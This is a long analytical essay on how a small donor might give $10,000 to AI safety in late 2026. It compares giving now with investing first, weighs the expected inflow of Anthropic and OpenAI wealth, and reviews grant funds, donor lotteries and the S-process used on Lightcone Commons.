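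Shares that staff do give may still take years to reach a working charity. Many will go into donor-advised funds, which have no minimum yearly payout. In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, says that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy, though he expects Anthropic's founders to keep their promises eventually. Adam Nash expects this generation to give sooner, but he has a commercial reason for optimism because he runs Daffy, which provides donor-advised funds to Anthropic's staff.

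### The OpenAI Foundation and the $37 billion estimate

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of the company behind ChatGPT, shows that a funder's wealth can be far larger than its giving. Its stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That year it gave away about $41 million, or roughly 2 cents for every $100 it owned.

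The OpenAI Foundation has been hiring and has committed $25 billion, but without a deadline. One of the three initial programmes on its website, "AI Resilience", supports technical work to reduce AI's risks, and another is research on curing diseases. La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) reports that the foundation also set aside $250 million in May to study AI's effects on jobs and the economy. A donor worried about extinction can't assume that a large share of the $25 billion will go to preventing it.

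In the most widely quoted forecast for the whole industry, Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that AI wealth could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. In the interview with Smith, Berger pointed out that this estimate assumes donors will spend 10 per cent of their roughly $370 billion in charitable assets each year. At the OpenAI Foundation's 2025 rate, they would give only about $90 million a year.

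The $37 billion also covers every cause. It is more than 20 times what AI safety received in 2026, so 5 per cent of it would roughly double the field's funding.

### How much may reach AI safety

The informal estimate that put AI safety funding at $1.6 billion for 2026 also includes a guess that good AI safety work will eventually get 17 per cent of the Anthropic founders' wealth and 14 per cent of the staff's. The author calls these figures quick guesses and tells readers not to rely on them.

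For the founders, 17 per cent comes to about $24 billion at the offer price. The guess about staff looks too high. It is based on staff owning 24 per cent of the company, which would make 14 per cent of their wealth about $50 billion. TechCrunch estimates that staff pledges and company matches together total only $66 billion at that price, so about three-quarters of that money would have to go to AI safety to reach $50 billion.

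TechCrunch's total may be too low. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that Anthropic says roughly 20 per cent of its shares will go to the public good. Those shares are worth $300 billion at the offer price, about $50 billion more than the promises in the table.

A more cautious guess is that AI safety gets a fifth of what founders and staff have pledged, including the match, and nothing from the Public Benefit Fund. That would be about $36 billion at the offer price. If donors spent a tenth of it each year, the field would receive an extra $3.6 billion, twice its current annual funding. If the field's needs stayed the same, the next dollar would do 43 to 68 per cent less good, using the k of 0.5 to 1 that seemed reasonable for AI safety. This won't all happen in 2027, since the founders must wait until late in the year to sell most of their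 shares.

### A rule for timing

The donor should give now if:

value per dollar now > value per dollar later × investment growth × chance that the money is still useful

Suppose a dollar does 1.0 unit of good today but would do only 0.6 in a year, because richer donors will have paid for the best projects by then. (This 0.6 is unrelated to the 0.6 used earlier for Coefficient's marginal grant.) Suppose also that the donor's savings grow by 30 per cent over the year, and that there is a 0.9 chance that money can still help. Waiting yields 0.6 × 1.3 × 0.9, or about 0.70 units, so giving now is better. Waiting would break even only if a dollar did about 0.85 units of good next year.

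Whether 0.6 is realistic depends on how fast the field's funding grows. The table keeps the other two assumptions and shows what waiting a year yields for each dollar the donor has today.

| Growth in AI safety funding over the year | Waiting yields, k = 0.5 | Waiting yields, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.07 | 0.98 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| 200% | 0.68 | 0.39 |

Funding roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026. The donor does better to give now unless growth slows to well under 60 per cent. But in some of these cases giving now is only slightly better, and the table leaves out any valuable new projects that AI progress might create. If AI progress made every project 10 per cent more valuable, waiting would be slightly better at 60 per cent growth and a k of 0.5.

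The 30 per cent return is also high, which favours waiting. At 7 per cent, which is closer to the long-run return of a broad share index, waiting yields 0.58 and breaks even only if a dollar does slightly more good next year than today.

AI shares would return the most when extra donations were least needed. Suppose the shares are equally likely to double or to fall by 40 per cent, an average gain of 30 per cent. If they double, other AI safety donors are much richer and a dollar does only 0.4 units of good. If they fall, those donors are poorer and a dollar does 0.8 units. The average is still 0.6 units per dollar, but waiting yields 0.58 units instead of 0.70 because the donor has the most money when each dollar does the least good.

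The chance that money is still useful accounts for several risks. AI could advance so quickly that donations no longer affect the outcome. The same worry applies to freed money that a large funder never spends. The donor might also lose interest in the cause or need the money for something else. Someone who accepts the shortest AI timelines might put the chance at 0.75 instead of 0.9, and waiting would then yield 0.59 even with 30 per cent growth.

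A large funder that follows the same rule will spend faster until it sees no advantage in giving now over giving later. A small donor with the same views would then have no reason to hurry. Coefficient has begun to spend faster, but a shortage of grantmaking staff probably keeps it from spending as early as it would like, so early gifts from other donors should still have some advantage.

### The case for giving early

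Jeff Kaufman, who leads a project to detect new pathogens, made the simplest argument for giving now in December 2025. If a lot of money will soon reach the charities a donor cares about, the donor's dollars do more good before it arrives. This is the rule above applied when the value of giving later is low, and it would hold even if AI were developing slowly.

Other arguments for giving early depend on opportunities that will pass. A policy group needs years to earn the trust of legislators and journalists, so a group that starts in 2028 can't do the work of one that started in 2026. Graduates who are now choosing between AI safety and a job improving AI models will have settled into careers by then. The 2026 midterm elections, which advocates of early giving also used to stress, are over. Donations for policy work can still influence what candidates say about AI in 2028 and what Congress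 does before then, but that is a longer period, so a few months' delay matters less.

Early money can also help build organisations for later donors to fund. New foundations will probably choose first from organisations that already exist. Suppose a $10,000 gift makes a small group 5 percentage points more likely to be ready for a $1 million grant. The grant would do 0.8 units of good per dollar there, and 0.6 if the foundation spent it on its next-best option, so funding the group would do 200,000 more units of good. The early gift is then worth 5 per cent of that, or 10,000 units, on top of whatever the group achieves with it directly. These numbers are invented, and most new groups won't get that far. But if the direct work is also worth 10,000 units, the later grant doubles the gift's value, even though the donor counts only a small share of the grant's benefit.

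The calculation depends on the gift being necessary, so it works best for a person or project still too small for Project Tailwind.

### The case for investing first

According to the informal 2026 estimate, AI safety will have more than $100 billion available in today's money, while funding the field's nonprofits until AI greatly surpasses humans would cost only about $7 billion. If so, philanthropists could fund every good nonprofit and still have most of their money left, which is an unusual argument for saving.

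The $7 billion figure comes from assuming that the nonprofits' spending starts at $1.5 billion a year and grows by 60 per cent annually, while invested money doubles every year. Because investments grow faster than spending, each later year requires less money set aside today. The author warns that the figure is unstable. If investments grew by 70 per cent a year instead of doubling, the cost would be about $25 billion. At 60 per cent or less, no fixed sum could pay for the growing spending indefinitely.

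The author would spend much of the remaining money on computing power once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI. Charities could then pay for large numbers of AI workers to do safety research, run experiments and monitor other systems. Little work has gone into preparing for this, and the author isn't certain that donors will be able to buy the computing power or use it well.

The estimate compares different times to spend $1 million of today's money. One unit is the good done by lowering the chance of an AI takeover by one in a million.

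| When donors spend the money | Units of good per $1 million | Compared with giving now |
|---|---|---|
| Before very rapid AI progress, on nonprofits | 1.5 | 100% |
| During it, with average investment returns | 0.4 | 27% |
| During it, with much better returns | 1 | 67% |
| After it, to gain influence over how people use resources in space | 0.5 | 33% |

The values for later spending already include investment growth. The last row assumes the money's share of world wealth grows 150-fold. The author thinks donors probably won't be able to use money this way at all.

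By these figures, a donor should give now, even though most of the field's money may eventually go to computing power. The first $7 billion or so does the most good, and the author thinks donors are spending it too slowly. Giving $10,000 today is estimated to do as much good as lowering the chance of takeover by about 1 in 67 million.

None of these values was measured, and the author describes those for later spending as unstable. For later spending to beat giving now at average returns, the value of computing power would have to be nearly four times as high. With the better returns, it would need to be only 1.5 times as high, which is a small error for a guess of this kind.

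Much therefore depends on whether a donor can earn those better returns. The author thinks someone who invests very aggressively and pays no tax could increase their share of world wealth 400-fold before AI greatly surpasses humans, and cites hedge funds that have recently multiplied their clients' money by about five each year. Commenters doubted that such funds could sustain those returns as they grew. One pointed out that someone who invests borrowed money can lose everything if events differ even slightly from the forecast. Hedge funds rarely accept anyone with only $10,000 to invest, so the average-return row is a better guide for this donor.

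### If the promised money disappears

The Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promised grants to AI safety and other effective altruism projects. FTX collapsed in November 2022 after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, misused customers' money. Many groups never received grants they had planned around, and some had to return money they had already received.

One commenter recalls that AI safety funding had perhaps doubled, and many people had left well-paid jobs to start new organisations. A few months later, funding was back to its old level, with many more people competing for it. Funders could be much more selective, so good projects went without money. A donor who had given everything early in 2022, expecting their money to matter less later, would have had nothing left when it mattered more.

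The timing rule can include this possibility. Suppose a dollar next year does 1.2 units of good if the new wealth fails to arrive, because groups will have expanded expecting it, and 0.6 if it does arrive. With a 20 per cent chance of failure, the average is 0.72 and waiting yields 0.84, so the donor should still give now. Waiting is better if the chance of failure exceeds about 42 per cent.

Another FTX seems much less likely than that. Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. Kaufman also argues that even if the industry collapsed, nobody would take back donations that staff had made from honestly earned shares.

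A fall in AI share prices is more likely, and it could hurt many funders at once. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is nearly all in OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders and staff have most of theirs in Anthropic. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, though he and Tuna moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025. A donor can't rely on Coefficient to replace lost gifts from Anthropic's staff if the same slump shrinks Coefficient's budget.

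AI companies' shares don't always fall together. On 4 December, most AI stocks dropped after a report that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets, but Anthropic's shares rose 4 per cent, apparently because investors expected it to win customers from OpenAI. A general loss of confidence in AI would probably hurt both companies' shares. A donor who decides to wait therefore has reason to keep the money in something other than AI shares, so that it holds its value if other donors' AI shares fall.

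Charities can also protect themselves in case gifts from Anthropic's staff don't arrive. Before supporting a group that plans to expand quickly in 2027, a donor can ask which of its new costs depend on those gifts and which it could cut without them.

### Work that AI shareholders may not fund

Some kinds of work may remain as short of funds as before, even after the new money arrives. Shareholders in AI companies could lose money if governments slow AI development, and critics expect them to prefer charities that don't threaten the industry. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, said it was reasonable to suspect that groups such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would receive little of the money.

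People who work at Anthropic tend to be more hopeful than its critics that companies can make advanced AI safe without stopping development. Karnofsky, who now works there, has argued for approaches that help companies reduce risk without slowing them down. Donors who agree will naturally fund technical research and model testing before campaigns for a pause, even if self-interest plays no part.

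Anthropic does fund some political work, and has given Public First Action $40 million this year. So the funding shortage is likely to be worst for groups that want to halt AI development or publicly oppose the company.

Some groups will also refuse the money. METR does not accept donations from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It says it has usually been stricter in practice. Its budget may therefore grow less than those of groups that accept gifts from anyone.

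The case for giving now is strongest for groups that Anthropic's staff are likely to support, since a dollar there may do much less good in a year. If the new donors avoid a group, a dollar may do as much good there next year as it does now. In that case, with the earlier growth rate and chance of usefulness, waiting yields 1.17, compared with 1.0 for giving now.

A campaign for a pause may be urgent for other reasons, though. If companies and governments will make important decisions in 2027, a later donation could come too late to influence them. If the donation lost 20 per cent of its value over the year, the yield from waiting would fall to 0.94, slightly below that of giving now. Richer organisations may also hire away the people such a group needs, which can make its work less productive even if its funding stays the same.

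By June 2027, the donor will know more about what Anthropic's staff are funding. If the effects in the original assumptions are spread evenly over the year, waiting six months to give a dollar achieves about 0.84 times as much as giving it now. To make up for the difference, the donor would have to use what they learn to find a group about a fifth better than the one they would choose today. A donor who has found no group they trust could easily do so, since groups can differ in value by far more than that. A donor who already knows a researcher with an urgent need for $10,000 is unlikely to gain as much by waiting.

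## Giving alone, through a fund or jointly with other donors

A donor who knows a researcher with an urgent need for $10,000 can send the money directly. Most donors don't know anyone like that, and looking takes time. If a donor values an hour at $50, 40 hours of searching costs $2,000, a fifth of the gift. The donor could instead let a fund manager choose, enter a lottery for the right to direct a much larger sum, or share the evaluation with other donors.

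### Which funds are open

Two of the best-known funds for small donors closed in 2026. One was the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, according to EA Funds, the grantmaking programme that ran it. The fund's *Closing the LTFF* explains that its managers wanted to spend their time on other work and thought a new team should build its own reputation under a new name. The managers are distributing up to three-quarters of the remaining money themselves, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and the rest goes to the fund's successor.

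Longview Philanthropy reported that its Emerging Challenges Fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $690, and made six grants. In *Emerging Challenges Fund*, Longview explains that a public fund needs sustained attention, while Longview's strength is advising major donors. The fund's last round includes only gifts that arrived by 30 September 2026. Longview still runs a private AI fund for people who give over $100,000.

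The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has raised more than $30 million and committed to more than 150 grants, according to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*. The fund has mostly worked with people who give at least $100,000 a year, so the donor should ask whether it would accept $10,000.

The Transformative AI Fund, the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, is open to donors of any size. It has a full-time team and began with about $1 million. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists a typical grant as $10,000 to $150,000. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund also takes public donations and passes on everything except payment fees. Some former managers of the Long-Term Future Fund plan to keep making grants through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, so it may suit donors who trusted their judgement.

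Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, still accepts gifts to its Risks and Resilience Fund, which used to pass its money to the two funds that closed. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says that Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements and found only one ready for evaluation, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. The organization will therefore hold most of the money donated since October until it has evaluated others in early 2027. Under the timing assumptions used earlier, a December gift that waits four months and earns no interest is worth about 81% as much as a gift that reaches a project now.

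### What a fund manager adds

EA Funds argues that individuals mostly hear about groups with good publicity, which tend to need extra money least. A fund that takes applications from anyone also hears from projects with no publicity. It can check a recipient and send the money more cheaply than a donor who has to arrange both for a single grant.

In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz worries about the same bias. The most obviously good opportunities probably already have money, so the visible groups that still need it are often ones that other funders considered and passed over. But he concludes that donors should give where they have local knowledge. A donor who knows that others haven't funded a project because they haven't heard of it has much less reason to worry.

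The Transformative AI Fund's smaller grants probably carry little risk of displacing Coefficient's money. Most fall below $200,000, the minimum for Coefficient's Project Tailwind, so Coefficient would rarely have made the same grant. A large backer that tops the fund up to a fixed total could still offset the donor's gift by giving less, so the donor should ask whether anyone has promised such a top-up.

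Giving through a fund can also save tax. An American can't deduct a gift made directly to a researcher but can usually deduct one made to a charity's fund, even if the fund then supports individuals. For the donor described earlier with an income of $200,000, the deduction lowers the cost of a $10,000 gift to $7,840. In return, the donor has to let the fund choose the recipient.

The new fund's main weakness is that it has no track record. EA Funds asks people to judge the fund by its quarterly reports, and plans to publish the first before the end of 2026.

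### Donor lotteries

In a donor lottery, people pool their gifts and draw one participant at random to decide where all the money goes. Each person's chance of winning equals their share of the pool. If the pool is $100,000, the donor's $10,000 gives them a 10 per cent chance of directing all of it, so the expected amount they direct is still $10,000.

The benefit comes from research. Suppose a week's research, costing $2,000 of the donor's time, would find a group 15 per cent better than the donor's first idea. On a gift of $10,000, the improvement is worth $1,500, which is less than the research costs. On $100,000, it is worth $15,000. The donor does the research only after winning, so the expected net gain is a 10 per cent chance of gaining $13,000, or $1,300.

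A donor who puts $10,000 into a $100,000 donor lottery has a 10% chance of choosing where the other participants' $90,000 goes, and a 90% chance of someone else choosing where the donor's $10,000 goes. On average, then, entering doesn't shift money towards the other participants' favourite charities. Shulman (2014), in *If big donors have much better opportunities than small donors*, suggested using casinos or financial derivatives to get the same chance of directing a larger sum, but a lottery between donors avoids the casino's cut.

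In *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin* (2016), Shulman later used lotteries to argue that small donors can expect to do at least as well at the margin as a foundation with billions. He first shows how a small donor can at least match the foundation. The donor can give, say, $10,000 to a group that the foundation supports and ask the foundation to cut its own grant by the same amount. The foundation then has $10,000 more to spend, so the gift does as much good as the foundation's last $10,000.

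To do better than that, the donor can enter lotteries for a chance to direct whatever sum is most effective. Shulman guessed that the best size was between $100,000 and $100 million. A donor with that much can pay for serious research, and risks much less by making a controversial grant than a multibillion-dollar foundation would. Such a donor can also spend more time on each dollar. Someone who spends 40 hours directing $100,000 handles $2,500 an hour, compared with at least $15,000 an hour for a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient.

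The minimum is less reassuring in AI safety than it sounds, because doing as much good as a large funder's last dollar doesn't help much if the funder may spend that dollar too late. In the running example, a fully displaced gift does less good than a gift to the alternative cause if p is 0.65.

The case for a lottery also depends on the hundred-thousandth dollar being able to do about as much good as the first. Suppose the donor knows a project that needs $20,000 and does 2 units of good per dollar, while everything else does 1. Giving $10,000 directly to the project does 20,000 units of good. Winning a $100,000 lottery would do 120,000 units, 40,000 through the project and 80,000 elsewhere, so a 10 per cent chance of winning does only an expected 12,000. Shulman recognised this problem and suggested that supporters of one cause could hold a lottery among themselves, which would at least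 keep the money within the cause.

Shulman argued that mid-sized donors can do more good per dollar than a major funder's marginal grants, and cited as evidence a donor-advised fund that Nick Beckstead ran with a private individual. The fund supported work on AI risk years before Open Philanthropy did. But Shulman had recommended similar gifts and so was partly judging their own advice. Beckstead also said that comparable opportunities became harder to find once Open Philanthropy entered the field.

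AnonymousEAForumAccount (2025) objected in *Donor Lotteries Aren't Worth the Effort* that a lottery picks its grantmaker at random rather than for skill, as a fund does. The author doubted that a random winner could outperform a professional after a week's research. Doing so might take 500 hours, which costs $25,000 at $50 an hour. With a $100,000 pot, the winner would have to do 25 per cent better than the fund to justify that time.

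Neel Nanda replied that a lottery saves effort even if the winner researches no more than they would have for a small gift, because the losers do no research. The winner can also hand the money to a fund. This resolves most of the objection if winners know when to defer to a fund. There is little evidence on whether they do, since the last published account by a winner is from the 2018–2019 lottery.

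Finding a donor lottery is now the bigger obstacle. In the last one run by Giving What We Can, for the 2024 giving season, 21 donors contributed $108,577.65 for a chance to direct $200,000, and a backer guaranteed the rest. *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* lists the lottery among the projects Giving What We Can decided to give up. Anyone who wants to enter one this December will probably have to organise it with friends.

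The first lottery, in January 2017, was organised that way. Eighteen people put a total of $45,650 into the AI researcher Paul Christiano's donor-advised fund. A random number published by a US government agency determined the winner, Timothy Telleen-Lawton, who had put in $5,050. US participants could deduct their gifts when they entered, whether or not they won. Participants had to trust Christiano, because no contract bound anyone to follow the winner's wishes. A donor-advised fund also can't pay for political campaigns.

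### The S-process and Lightcone Commons

Telleen-Lawton is now among the smaller funders on Lightcone Commons. The platform divides costs using the S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund developed. That fund and an earlier programme, Lightspeed Grants, have used it to distribute more than $100 million.

Each funder states how much they value each additional dollar to each charity, so they may rank one charity's second $50,000 below another's first. The funders then take turns paying for the remaining option they value most. Those with more money pay for more, so two funders who want to fund the same thing split its cost in proportion to their budgets.

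Suppose donor A has $60,000 and donor B has $40,000, and both rank the first $50,000 given to charity X above any other use of their money. They take turns giving X $10,000, starting with A, until it has received $50,000. A has then given $30,000 and B $20,000, the same 60:40 ratio as their budgets. Each donor gives the rest to their own second choice.

| What they report | A gives X | B gives X | A has left | B has left |
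|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report their real ranking | $30,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| B hides its interest in X | $50,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Both hide their interest | $0 | $0 | $60,000 | $40,000 |

If B hides its interest in X, it has another $20,000 for its second choice, at A's expense. As in the giver's dilemma, this benefits B only if A would have spent the money differently. If A and B both hide their interest, X gets nothing.

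The platform's rules discourage this without ruling it out. According to *Lightcone Commons*, funders can normally see each other's rankings, and if one changes its ranking or budget, the others can respond before anything becomes final. Mowshowitz, who agreed to evaluate grants for the first round, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that people can game the process somewhat, but only in obvious ways. Other funders would plausibly notice if one suddenly dropped a charity it had supported for years, but it would be much harder to detect a funder slightly understating its enthusiasm.

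The S-process can fully displace an outside gift and still do little harm. If the donor gives X $10,000 before the round, X needs only $40,000 more, so A saves $6,000 and B saves $4,000, which makes the displacement rate 1. But A and B spend the savings on their next choices in the same round, and funders on Lightcone Commons must pay within two months or lose the right to take part again. So p is close to 1, and the donor loses only the difference in value between X and those next choices.

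Funders on the platform can rank evaluators instead of assessing charities themselves, and the S-process divides their money between the evaluators' recommendations in the same way. Habryka estimates that a funder who brings a trusted evaluator needs two or three hours, one who has to choose an evaluator needs about 10, and one who assesses charities directly needs about 50.

The evaluators, who include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold different views from Coefficient's staff. The institute is one of the groups that Anthropic's staff may be reluctant to support. The money is less independent, because the first round depended partly on Moskovitz. The tentative list came to about $24 million, including $10 million that Tallinn offered on condition that others gave $10 million. Without the $5 million or so from Moskovitz, the others had offered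 only about $9.3 million, which would not have met that condition.

The donor with $10,000 can't easily join alone, because Habryka wants funders who think they may well give at least $50,000 in a round. Five such donors could join together. Evaluators and the platform charge 5 per cent between them, or $500 on a $10,000 gift, which is the value of 10 hours of the donor's time. Giving to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund is a simpler, indirect way to take part, since that fund planned to put about $2 million into the first round, but the donor would have to ask whether it will do so again.

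Small donors can also benefit from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) matching pledges. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* gives the example of a 2-to-1 match, in which a $10,000 gift brings the charity another $20,000. If a dollar to the charity does 1 unit of good, and each matching dollar would otherwise have done 0.6 units without delay, the gift is worth 3 − 1.2, or 1.8 units per dollar. This holds only while part of the pledge remains unclaimed and other donors wouldn't have claimed it anyway.

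### What pooling can lose

Critics of pooling argue that it loses the differences in judgement that make independent donors useful. Suppose five donors each have a favourite project that they rate at 10 units of good per dollar and that the other four rate at zero. All five rate a well-known group at 4. A committee that averages their scores gives each favourite a 2 and sends all the money to the well-known group. If the donors gave separately, each would fund their own favourite. If each favourite is in fact worth either 10 or nothing, separate giving does more good as long as over 40 per cent of them are worth 10.

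Public funds have other reasons to avoid unusual projects. Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote that many of the grants that most excited him carried legal risks or could harm the reputation of the charity that hosted the fund. Over time, he changed which grants he would consider, to suit the host. Longview kept its more ambitious and confidential grants for its private funds, which report only to their donors. Small donors therefore had access to its more cautious work.

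The usual reply is that most donors don't have time to find the gaps that funds miss. Their independence may also add little in practice. If five people each pick a charity from the same list of recommendations, they are all relying on the same judgement, and the well-known group still gets the money. Averaging donors' views loses valuable information mainly when one of them has first-hand knowledge of a project.

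Lotteries and the S-process avoid much of the averaging. A lottery winner decides alone, and on Lightcone Commons nobody can veto a grant that another funder wants to make. But a lottery is a poor choice for a donor with an unusual idea that needs $10,000, because it leaves a 90 per cent chance that they can't fund it. A commenter on *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season* wanted such donors to support their own ideas rather than enter a lottery or give to EA Funds.

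| Route for $10,000 in December 2026 | Donor's research time | When a project gets the money | US tax deduction | Who decides | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gift | Little if the donor knows the recipient, otherwise perhaps 40 hours | Within days | Yes for a c3, no for a c4 or an individual | The donor | Depends on the group's main funder |
| Transformative AI Fund | An hour or two | Weeks or months | Usually | A new full-time team | Probably low for small grants |
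| Risks and Resilience Fund | An hour or two | Mostly spring 2027 or later | Usually | Evaluators that Giving What We Can trusts | Depends on their choices |
| Private lottery | An hour or two, then 40 or more after a win | After the winner's research | On entry, if a charity holds the pool | The winner | Depends on the winner's choice |
| Lightcone Commons, in a group of five | 2 to 50 hours | Within two months of a round's end | Depends on the recipient | The group or its chosen evaluators | High for popular groups, but funders soon spend the savings |

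The Transformative AI Fund is probably the most practical choice for a donor who has no private knowledge and no friends who want to organise a lottery. It makes the kind of small grants that Coefficient is least likely to make. The donor can wait for the fund's first quarterly report, due by the end of December, and still give in time to claim the deduction for 2026. If the report shows slow decisions or a large unspent balance, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund is an alternative with more experienced grantmakers.
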